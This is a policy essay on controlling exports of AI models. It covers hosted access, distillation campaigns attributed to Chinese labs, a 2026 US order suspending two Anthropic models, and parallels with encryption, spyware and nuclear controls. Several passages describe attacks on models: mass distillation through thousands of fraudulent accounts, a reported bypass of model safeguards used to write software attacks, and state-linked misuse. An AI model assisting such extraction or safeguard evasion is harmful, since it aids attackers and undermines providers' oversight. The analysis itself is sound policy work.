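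Supporters of control like hosted access because the provider can later cut off a buyer it misjudged. In the earlier example, selling copies to all ten buyers caused a net loss of 118, mostly because one dangerous buyer brought an expected harm of 200. Suppose that harm builds up evenly over a year and the provider cuts the buyer off after a month. The expected harm falls to about 17, and selling access to all ten produces a net gain of about 56. Refusing the dangerous buyer at the start would still be better, with a net gain of 72, and the calculation doesn't hold for an attacker who needs only a week to do the harm.

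Free traders like selling access because the provider can accept almost any customer without judging them perfectly in advance. Stout wants providers to do most of the policing of misuse, partly for a legal reason. Procurement bans and the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive certain American goods, restrict transactions and services. They don't stop anybody from downloading a public file, and the emergency-powers law behind many American sanctions exempts informational materials. Stout therefore expects restrictions on services to fare best in court.

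Hosting also helps the seller recover the cost of the model. In the earlier example, the seller could do so only by charging the three countries different prices (100, 40 and 10), and untraceable resale made that impossible. A country with hosted access has no model file to resell. It could resell the use of its account, but the provider may notice and close the account.

Some of these checks could even apply to open-weight models. In a July 2026 letter cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, an association of American start-ups pointed out that most customers will reach the largest open models through cloud companies. Those companies can verify users and keep logs. But a customer refused by one host can try another, and seven hosts were selling access to K3 on the day its weights came out.

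### What distillation transfers

A distiller trains its own model, the student, to reproduce a stronger model's replies in an area it wants to improve, such as programming. Training adjusts the student's weights to make each token of those replies more probable. If the student gives each token of a ten-token reply a probability of 50 percent, it will produce the whole reply about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises that probability to 90 percent, it will produce the reply about once in three attempts.

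The stronger model can also score the student's attempts at a task, and training then rewards high-scoring behaviour to make it more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said distillation lets a competitor extract the gains from this costly stage of development.

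An outside distiller doesn't get the weights, and it gets little that its questions didn't cover. It usually sees only the words the stronger model chose. Developers, who routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions of their products, can also use the probabilities of the words the model didn't choose. An outside distiller also needs its own chips, and Klein said advanced chips still matter a great deal.

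Anthropic argues in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is plausible, because a distiller mainly wants useful answers and has little reason to collect refusals. But the distiller could train its own safeguards into the model, so weak safeguards are partly its choice. If it then publishes the weights, abilities that were first sold through access, the easiest route to control, end up in a file that nobody can recall.

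### The accusations and the replies

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic was already restricting who could buy access, since it does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. By its own account that restriction failed, though it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Just Security reported that OpenAI and Google disclosed similar attempts on their own models that month.

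Anthropic next accused Alibaba in a letter to two senators, which Music Business Worldwide describes in *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. In September, Anthropic counted nearly 200 million exchanges across five campaigns to distill Claude, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). Alibaba accounted for about three quarters of them. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives the number of accounts.

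| Date of Anthropic's claim | Accused | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Weeks to months | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| 10 June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 1,150 |
| 10 September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 | About 43,000 |

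The two claims about Alibaba cover overlapping dates, so adding them might count some exchanges twice. The last row gives some support to Stout's complaint that American companies guard their services badly. Each account sent about 470 requests a day for three months. A busy software team might send that many, but thousands of teams probably wouldn't all use the same instructions, and Anthropic said these accounts all used one fixed prompt.

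If each reply had 1,000 tokens, 200 million replies would contain 200 billion, a tenth of the number Meta used to train Llama 2. That is too little to train a frontier model from scratch, but it is a lot of additional training data for an existing one. The replies would cost $10 million at $50 per million tokens, the price Exame gives for Fable's output. Training GPT-4 cost more than ten times as much. These estimates are rough and don't measure how much the student models improved. Klein called the gains "substantial", but Anthropic could not measure them precisely.

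Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot on 22 July of distilling Fable to develop K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used similar servers in Thailand (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Moonshot had not publicly responded by the next day.

The public evidence about K3 is weak. The Insider, a Russian news site, reported that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. That suggests K3 was trained on text from Claude, but the text could have come from older Claude models or from public websites. Hamit reports doubts that Fable could have been the main source, because K3 came out so soon after it. Fable was also unavailable abroad for nearly three weeks of that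 time. Other researchers objected that the government had shown no evidence, and they pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

On 8 September the FBI and two other American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of systematically mining American models since 2024. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards and said the charges had no basis in fact or law and turned a normal industry technique into a political weapon, according to Now Finance's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, had earlier called Anthropic's charges an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

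Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with the companies they accuse of distillation. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has consistently supported export restrictions. Anthropic cites distillation to explain why Chinese progress doesn't prove that chip controls fail, and it has asked Congress to penalise the distillers and close loopholes in those controls. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for allegedly copying song lyrics without a licence to train Claude, which Anthropic defends as fair use.

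Most of the evidence is in the accusers' private records, but several companies have reported the same activity, and Anthropic's claims are specific about dates and quantities. It is therefore reasonable to believe that large-scale distillation took place. Much less public evidence supports the claim that K3's quality was due to Fable.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions in July, but the US does not appear to have imposed any by late November, at least on Moonshot. The Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres from 19 November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Providers had meanwhile improved their own defences, and one source said this was partly why a model from Z.ai, another Chinese company, was delayed.

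### Depending on somebody else's switch

The provider's power to cut off a dangerous customer also lets it, or its government, cut off a hospital. Woodward and Rogoyski stress how quickly this can happen. When Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos under an order in June 2026, businesses lost access in the middle of tasks. Buying the models through a different cloud company didn't help, because the order applied to Anthropic itself.

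A government that can choose whose access to restore can also ask for something in return. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership. Access might also end for commercial reasons, since the leading developers depend on investors' confidence.

Hosted access also exposes a buyer's questions. In September Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had passed some of its customers' requests to Claude without telling them and shown them Claude's replies. Now Finance puts the number at nearly 300,000 requests in ten days and reports a similar allegation against DeepSeek. Anthropic said that some exchanges contained sensitive information from large companies and people linked to governments. If the allegations are true, a ministry that thought it was using a Chinese model may have revealed sensitive information to companies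 in both China and the United States.

Woodward and Rogoyski don't think most countries should respond by training frontier models, since a single training run may cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. They recommend combining several cheaper protections. A country would negotiate guarantees of access, run some models on computers it controls, keep open-weight models in reserve and share larger facilities with its neighbours. It would also train its own specialists and maintain ordinary computer security.

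By one estimate, local computers for government and essential services would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and adapting an open model to a national language would cost less than $10 million. Important users should have at least two suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and should regularly practise switching to the backup. A June 2026 presidential memorandum gave US national-security agencies similar advice, telling them to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control.

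For example, if a hosted model is worth 100 a year to a country, losing it for six months would cost 50. A reserve that provided 60 percent of that value would cut the loss to 20. If the chance of a six-month withdrawal is 10 percent a year, the reserve saves only 3 a year on average, which may not cover its cost. But it would be worth much more if the withdrawal came during a cyberattack, and it would make threats to withdraw access less effective.

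Woodward and Rogoyski want countries to store the reserve's weights themselves, because a government could close a download site as easily as a hosted service. Even then, China might withhold future models, and K3 still needs a large installation to serve many users. Local data centres may not give countries much independence either. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, found that about 70 percent of the national AI projects it counted involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

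### Would a guarantee of access hold?

A provider can't promise to disobey its government, even if it promises compensation for its own failures. Customers who lost Fable in June usually had no contractual remedy, because Anthropic was following a legal order. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want governments to promise published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies for those cut off.

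Suppose breaking a promise not to cut off a buyer would do the seller's government 50 units of harm through compensation and lost trust. The government would keep the promise in a trade dispute if cutting off the buyer would gain it only 30 units, but would break it if it feared an attack that would do 500 units of harm. Outsiders may be unable to tell which situation the government faces, and a government in a trade dispute has an incentive to claim an emergency. Requiring advance notice creates a similar problem, because giving a hospital 90 days to change suppliers would also give a spy 90 more days with the model.

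Some buyers can make a seller's promise more credible because they have something the seller needs. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes the machines used to manufacture advanced chips, and Taiwan has the leading chip manufacturer. Small countries have less to bargain with unless they negotiate together. American developers' growing foreign revenue gives them a reason to oppose withdrawals, though it did not prevent the June withdrawal.

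A more modest guarantee would be easier to believe. The seller's government could keep the right to withdraw the newest model but promise to leave the previous one running. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest preserving access for allies' cyber security agencies, operators of essential infrastructure and teams that respond to cyber incidents, even when everyone else loses it. A sealed copy could also be kept in the buyer's country and opened if access ends. But the buyer would then receive the weights during a quarrel with the seller, when the seller would least want it to have them.

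The GPS precedent suggests that many countries will build a backup whatever they are promised. Each additional guarantee also reduces the control that made hosted access attractive to the seller's government.

### When the answer is the export

A model's answer may contain technical information that the law controls, even if the weights never leave the provider's computers. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that two sets of American rules, the Export Administration Regulations and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, define such information by its content, regardless of who or what produced it. The arms regulations cover data needed to design or produce military equipment, so an answer detailed enough to help build a missile guidance system could need a licence, just as an engineer's drawing would.

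The Law Reform Institute, a policy research group, tested models from four leading American developers with the help of an expert on the arms regulations. Every model produced information that the law would probably control in at least one category of military equipment. The testers asked straightforward questions without trying to trick the models. They did not build anything to check the answers, so the test does not show that the information would work.

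The company that runs the model is probably the exporter, since it decides who gets access. It can be liable in a civil case even if a user obtained the answer by deception. The exemption for published information will cover many answers, because models are trained largely on public sources. It may not cover an answer that combines scattered facts into a new design, and a reply to one user is not a publication.

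A provider can't easily apply these rules to each answer. An expert may need hours to decide whether one document is controlled, and the result depends on the user's nationality and location, which the user can misstate. Suppose a provider gives a billion answers a day and one in a million is controlled. A filter that catches 99 percent of those and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of the rest would block about a million harmless answers a day and let ten controlled ones through.

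An article in Just Security recommends that the government focus on the most sensitive subjects and consider whether foreign models give the same answers. When the article appeared, neither responsible agency had issued authoritative guidance. A narrow rule would be workable for information that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but a broad one would mostly send engineers with ordinary questions to foreign or open-weight models.

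### Which misuse can a provider stop in time?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, apparently linked to the Russian state, used Claude against more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. In another case, criminals stole a customer's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, which Anthropic's checks on the genuine customer could not prevent. Anthropic stopped both operations only after people had been harmed.

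Hosted access works best against misuse that depends on daily access to the model. A police force that uses it to read citizens' messages loses the ability when the provider closes its account, whereas it could keep using a downloaded copy. Closing an account comes too late if the customer needed only one dangerous answer, so for subjects such as pathogens the provider has to verify the customer or refuse the request beforehand. Distillers, who train their own model on the hosted model's answers, need many of them, so the provider has a chance to notice them before they have collected enough.

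A customer who loses access can also switch to an open-weight model. Such models may be only six or seven months behind at hacking, so an attacker whose account is closed might lose little more than the latest improvements. Hosting gives the provider the most control over abilities that no open model yet has, as long as nobody steals the provider's weights.

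## How have controls on other easily copied technologies fared?

Until 1996 the United States regulated strong encryption as a munition, under the same rules as missiles. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Like an AI model, an encryption program is a file that anyone can copy for almost nothing and send abroad unseen. Opponents of AI controls often cite the American failure to contain encryption. Governments have since tried to control hacking tools and the spyware that companies sell to police forces, but they have had more success with nuclear material.

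### Encryption as a munition

The strength of encryption depends on the length of the key, counted in binary digits, or bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In 1994 the State Department refused most applications to export software with keys longer than 40 bits, as Kehl, Wilson and Bankston recount in *Doomed to Repeat History?* (2015).

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at a billion a second | American export policy |
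|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes | The usual limit in 1994 |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years | No licence needed under the policy of September 1998 |
| 128 bits | 340 trillion trillion trillion | About 10 billion trillion years | Open to most non-government buyers from January 2000 |

Officials wanted to keep reading foreign messages. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists delaying the spread of strong encryption as one of the controls' two main purposes. Apple, Microsoft and Lotus made separate foreign versions of their products with weak encryption or none. Many other companies couldn't afford two versions, so they sold the weak one to Americans as well.

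In June 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann gave away PGP, a program for encrypting email. The Senate was considering a resolution in favour of secret government access, and Zimmermann explains in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann* that he wanted Americans to have encryption before it became illegal. PGP soon spread around the world, though he always denied putting it on the Internet himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). Customs officers investigated him for three years, and prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996, but even a conviction would not have removed the copies already on foreign computers.

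Export rules treated source code on paper and on disk differently. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked whether he could export a cryptography textbook and a floppy disk containing the same source code. The State Department said that the book could be exported freely but the disk was a controlled defence item. MIT Press then asked the department whether a book of PGP's complete source code needed a licence, received no answer, and published it for $55 in a typeface that a scanner could read. European volunteers later scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a newer version to produce a legal copy abroad. Exporting a large model this way would be impractical, since K3's weights would fill about a billion pages at 1,500 bytes a page.

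Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court. He had noticed that the government controlled encryption but not hash functions, which are programs that reduce data to a short fingerprint, even though they could easily be used to encrypt. To show how little sense this made, he wrote Snuffle, a program of under four printed pages that built an encryption system around a hash function. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it.

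In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three judges on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit sided with Bernstein. They held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is a means of expression, because cryptographers use it to explain ideas much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint on speech, which American courts rarely allow. The judges also objected that officials could refuse any export they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, that there was no deadline once an application went to the President, and that no court could review the decision.

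The ruling is a weaker precedent for AI than it may appear. The judges left open whether object code, the form that a computer runs, deserves the same protection, and a person can learn even less from reading a file of weights than from reading object code. The government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would do immediate and irreparable harm, harm that might have justified a restraint. The court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, then dismissed it in April 2000 because the government had changed the rules, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Whether model weights count as speech is still in dispute.

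### Why the encryption controls fell

The Clinton administration relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control list. It hoped that companies would in return accept key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of each user's key for the police. Companies and privacy groups resisted, and in 1998 the administration dropped that condition for 56-bit products. In September 1999 it announced that it would end nearly all limits on retail encryption. Controls remained on sales to sanctioned countries and to foreign governments and armies, so the remaining rules depended mostly on the recipient.

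PGP was available abroad for most of the decade in which the controls operated, so copying alone did not defeat them. Foreign competition made them much harder to defend. By June 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted over 500 foreign companies, in nearly 70 countries, that made or sold encryption products, and found the products comparable in quality to American ones. The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington research group that supported Bernstein in court, predicted that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. A bill to relax the controls had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, a majority. Bernstein's victory, four months before the White House changed its policy, probably added to the pressure.

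The export controls on encryption probably achieved some of the delay that officials wanted. A foreigner who cared about secrecy could get PGP, but most people used whatever encryption came with their software, and the export versions were weak. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how much this helped. The Economic Strategy Institute found "no discernible impact on national security", but the agencies would not have disclosed whose messages they were reading.

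The weak versions also put users at risk long after the controls ended. In March 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make some Android and Apple devices use the old export-grade keys when connecting to certain websites. An attacker could by then crack such a key in hours and steal the user's passwords. Kehl and colleagues, who campaign for strong encryption, blame this flaw, and a similar one found two months later, on the decision to make separate domestic and export versions. A deliberately weakened export model would leave foreign hospitals and banks with a poorer tool for finding their own security flaws, though it would not endanger the original model in this way.

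Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. Criminals also use it to lock victims' files for ransom, but an encryption program can't find a way into a victim's network, as some AI models can. Losing control of encryption mostly hurt governments that wanted to eavesdrop, while a dangerous AI model may hurt people who have never used it.

Encryption was also much cheaper to make and run. One programmer wrote the first version of PGP, and it ran on a home computer. A frontier model costs vastly more to train and needs data-centre hardware to run at full quality. Customers who couldn't get American encryption could turn to suppliers in nearly 70 countries, whereas nearly all the close substitutes for American frontier models are in China. Foreign supply can therefore defeat controls on models too, but only as long as a few Chinese companies and their government choose to provide it.

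### Tools for breaking into computers

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 governments, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe, that agree on common lists of goods and software to control. Each government writes its own rules. In December 2013 the group added tools connected with "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's commands. European companies had been selling such tools to governments that spied on dissidents. Scher considers the 2013 addition the closest precedent for multilateral export controls on a category of software.

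The negotiators listed the systems that create, deliver or control intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but left off the software itself so that a traveller with an infected phone would not become an exporter. Security researchers objected that the list still covered their daily work. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes a program that exploits it and sends the details to the maker of the flawed software, who may be in another country. Companies also hire testers to break into their networks with the same tools that criminals use.

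The Commerce Department published a draft rule in May 2015 and received more than 250 comments, nearly all of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands of export licences. A month's wait for a licence would leave a flaw unfixed for another month. HP withdrew that year from a contest in Japan that awards researchers prizes for disclosing flaws, because it thought the licensing was too complicated.

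The department abandoned the draft, and American negotiators asked the other Wassenaar governments to change the listing. In December 2017 the group exempted vulnerability reporting and cyber incident response. The department issued a new rule in October 2021, which took effect the following March. It lets companies export most of these tools without a licence but still restricts exports to many government buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Companies also need a licence if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer without its owner's permission.

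More than eight years passed between the listing and a working American rule. If open models are six or seven months behind the leading models at hacking, a delay that long would let their makers catch up with the leading models of the day more than a dozen times.

European governments applied the listing sooner, with mixed results. Hacking Team, a company in Milan, needed Italian permission for its exports. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of its internal files, which showed that its customers had included Sudan. Italy revoked the company's general export licence the next year. But the files also contained Hacking Team's source code and working attacks. The licence covered only sales, so it didn't stop criminals from using one of the attacks within days of the leak.

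AI models, like intrusion software, can be used for both attack and defence. Officials were eventually able to exempt defensive work on intrusion software because reporting a flaw is a recognisable activity. A model's weights have no particular purpose until someone gives the model a task, so an exemption for defensive models would cover any buyer who claimed to be a defender.

### Spyware sold to approved governments

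Commercial spyware is the closest parallel to selling AI models only to vetted buyers. The best-known product is Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. It can take over a phone without the owner clicking on anything, read the messages and switch on the microphone. Israel's defence ministry must license each export, and NSO says customers may use Pegasus only against terrorism and serious crime.

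Approved buyers nevertheless abused the Pegasus spyware. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that somebody had tried to install it on the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, a human-rights campaigner in the United Arab Emirates. The group later found attempts in Mexico against journalists and supporters of a tax on sugary drinks. Democracies were not reliably safe customers either. Poland's justice minister reported in 2024 that Polish agencies had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Some were presumably genuine suspects, but others were opposition politicians.

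Israel's licensing did block some sales. Israel reportedly stopped Ukraine from buying Pegasus to avoid angering Russia. But governments that license exports have much less reason to worry about what a friendly buyer does to its own citizens than about their own foreign relations.

NSO had more power over its customers than a company selling a model's weights would have. Apple and Google keep fixing the flaws that Pegasus exploits, so customers depend on NSO for new exploits. NSO could cut them off, and says it has done so several times. But it also said it did not routinely see whom its customers were targeting, and outsiders discovered many of the abuses by examining victims' phones. A company that hosts an AI model can read the requests, unless it has promised privacy to a government customer.

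In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and another Israeli company, Candiru, on its Entity List of restricted foreign buyers because of the customers they had sold to. Within weeks the credit-rating company Moody's warned that NSO might default on its debts, and Israel reportedly cut the number of countries eligible to buy its cyber tools from 102 to 37.

Other companies continued to sell spyware. In 2023 the department listed Intellexa, which makes a rival product called Predator. In early 2025 WhatsApp warned roughly 90 users that they had been targets of spyware from Paragon, a company that had presented itself as a supplier to democracies. The targets included an Italian journalist, and Paragon ended its contracts with Italy.

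Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to get governments, companies and researchers to agree on limits for commercial hacking tools. Its code of practice, published in April 2025, asks governments to consider human rights when they license exports, to supervise their own agencies' use of spyware, and to avoid buying from irresponsible companies. More than 20 governments endorsed it, though Israel was not among the first supporters. The code is voluntary, but governments could pressure spyware companies by refusing to buy from them, because governments are almost their only lawful customers. Companies that sell AI models have millions of other customers, so a government boycott would hurt them much less.

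### Why uranium is easier to control

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the type a bomb needs. A weapons programme usually raises that share to about 90 percent by spinning the uranium as a gas in thousands of centrifuges. Bombs can also be made from plutonium, which requires a reactor and a plant to extract it from used fuel.

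Nuclear material is also countable. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, tracks each country's stock with records, seals, cameras and visits. If a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms, receives 200 and ships 150, it should have 1,050 left. If inspectors find 1,030, then 20 kilograms are unaccounted for. The same kind of audit would not detect the copying of an AI model, because the original stays where it was.

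AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear regime an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that outsiders can't get without them. Even so, Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s, and his network later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A stolen file of model weights is ready to run, but Pakistan needed years to turn the designs into enriched uranium, and Libya gave up its programme in 2003 before it had a working enrichment plant.

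Nuclear controls have been hard to enforce, even with a scarce material to track. Enforcement has taken decades of diplomacy and inspections and, in June 2025, Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's enrichment sites. A government that bombed a data centre would destroy valuable chips, but it could not know whether it had destroyed every copy of a model.

Gomes concludes that open weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges". This is true of a published file but less so of a frontier model still in development, because training one takes large numbers of advanced chips, physical goods that only a few companies can make. AI Frontiers describes chips as the nearest thing AI has to uranium, but notes that smugglers already move them and that China may learn to make its own.

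AI Frontiers also observes that even an old, crude nuclear weapon gives a country enormous power, whereas the value of AI depends on how good it is. This makes secrecy less hopeless for most uses of AI, because a country that stole last year's model still lacks this year's. Help with making a pathogen is an exception, because an old model that can provide it remains dangerous.

Kapoor and Narayanan think a control that depends on a single chokepoint is fragile, because one discovery that made training cheaper could defeat it. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and eventually access to hosted models too. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather focus on fixing hospital and power-grid software and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would help against attackers whatever tools they used. They accept that withholding the most advanced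 systems may help in the short run, while defenders prepare.

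## What have the United States and China done to control model exports?

The United States has twice tried to license AI models themselves. It issued a general rule in January 2025 but never enforced it, and it sent an order to a single company in June 2026 but withdrew it after 18 days. China proposed its own licensing system in October 2026, and its new list was apparently still a draft in early December. Licensing suits goods that a seller knowingly hands over to a buyer it can name, but anyone who holds a model can copy it.

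### A licence for secret weights

WilmerHale dates the 2025 framework, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, to 15 January. Most of it concerned chips, but it also added category 4E091 to the Commerce Department's control list, which covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip, which performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second in training, would need almost 8,000 years to do that many. A developer with 30,000 such chips would need about three months.

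Developers can count training operations before anyone has tested the model, so the threshold was easy to apply. But a fixed threshold would soon have missed new models about as capable as the ones it originally covered. At the earlier pace of algorithmic progress, which halved the computing power needed about every eight months, a developer in November 2026 could have matched a January 2025 model trained with 10^26 operations by using about 1.5 × 10^25. The largest Chinese models used more than that, roughly 2 × 10^25, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI that ChinaTalk (2026) cites.

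The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". In practice it chose not to enforce the rule, and the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. A new rule of 15 November 2026, which mainly concerned remote use of chips, formally rescinded it. WilmerHale noted that the new rule would take effect only on publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The new rule's restrictions on chips applied from 19 November.

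Nobody enforced the control on weights, so it provides no evidence of how well such licensing works. It would probably have worked best on open dealings between large companies, since a thief or a disloyal employee would not have applied for a licence. Few developers can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, and one that wanted to install its model in a foreign data centre would have had good reason to apply.

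### Eighteen days without Fable

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person anywhere. This included foreigners on Anthropic's staff in the United States, but not lawful residents.

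Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the national-security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Mayer Brown cites reports that another American company had alerted senior officials to the problem. Researchers had apparently bypassed the safeguards and could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

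Lutnick cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation on exports for military intelligence in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela. The order, however, applied to all foreigners, including Canadians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using that worry to justify a licence requirement for every foreigner.

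Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. An internet address shows a user's rough location but not their nationality, and business customers share their access with employees Anthropic doesn't know. If a provider had a million foreign users, a check that identified 99 percent of them would still leave 10,000 with access, and each could put the provider in breach of the order.

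Nationality was also a poor guide to the reported danger. An American criminal could have used the same method to bypass the safeguards, and a foreign spy could have used an American's account. The shutdown took the models away from people who used them to protect computer systems, as CEPA complained.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic announced that it could supply the model to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that more than 100 institutions got Mythos back. Fable remained unavailable until the Commerce Department ended the whole order, which Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude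 Fable 5* (2026) dates to 30 June.

The government could enforce its order within hours because Anthropic's customers had no copies. The exemption for trusted partners was more precise than the original order because officials could list known organisations and let each one take responsibility for its staff. A provider can't do that for millions of individual customers.

### Is a reply an export?

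It is unclear whether an American company exports anything when someone in Toronto sends a question to a model on its computers and reads the reply. For foreigners inside the United States, the answer depends on what counts as a release, because a deemed export is a release of technology or source code. According to the Harvard Law Review essay on the order, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release. Potential access to technology is not a release either, because it reveals nothing. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau also said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown reports that the opinions are still on the bureau's website and that companies have relied on them widely.

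Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had argued for the bill, which suggests that officials doubted they already had this power. The bill has not become law, but the bureau claimed part of the power in its November rule on chips.

The order also had legal defenders. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless 2026) sets out the case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model, with both civilian and military uses, is the kind of product they exist to cover. On this view, officials who fear a dangerous export should stop it first and examine the technical evidence afterwards. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

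The government could also argue that access counts as a release because a customer can distill the model from enough replies. The Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make every reply a release. The comparison is imperfect, since distillation may be easier than reconstructing source code. But the government's argument would treat the reply to a student's single question as an export because another user might ask enough questions to distill the model.

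A model's reply may also count as an export because of the technical information in it, but Lutnick's order named the models, not particular replies. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that the order did not identify one.

Anthropic might also have relied on the exemption for published software. If giving someone access to a model counts as releasing it, Anthropic had already released Fable to its many customers. The Harvard Law Review calls this a plausible defence, but a court might reply that the customers never had a model they could pass on.

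It is also unclear whether the Treasury's sanctions powers would have supported the order. Its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but a model's replies might fall under the exemption for informational materials.

On 23 June, Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington, which briefly gave a court the chance to settle some of these questions. Legion employed Canadian developers in Canada and had been using Fable to build its products, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It argued that the department had exceeded its authority and that the model was informational material, and said the harm to its business was "immediate, irreparable and existential". Anthropic did not join the challenge, and a spokesperson thanked the administration for working to resolve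 the matter quickly.

*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order. The suit therefore produced no ruling on whether access is an export, and the department could send another company a similar letter. A developer that received one would have reason to negotiate instead of suing, because it needs the government's goodwill for its next model and could lose weeks of sales waiting for a judge.

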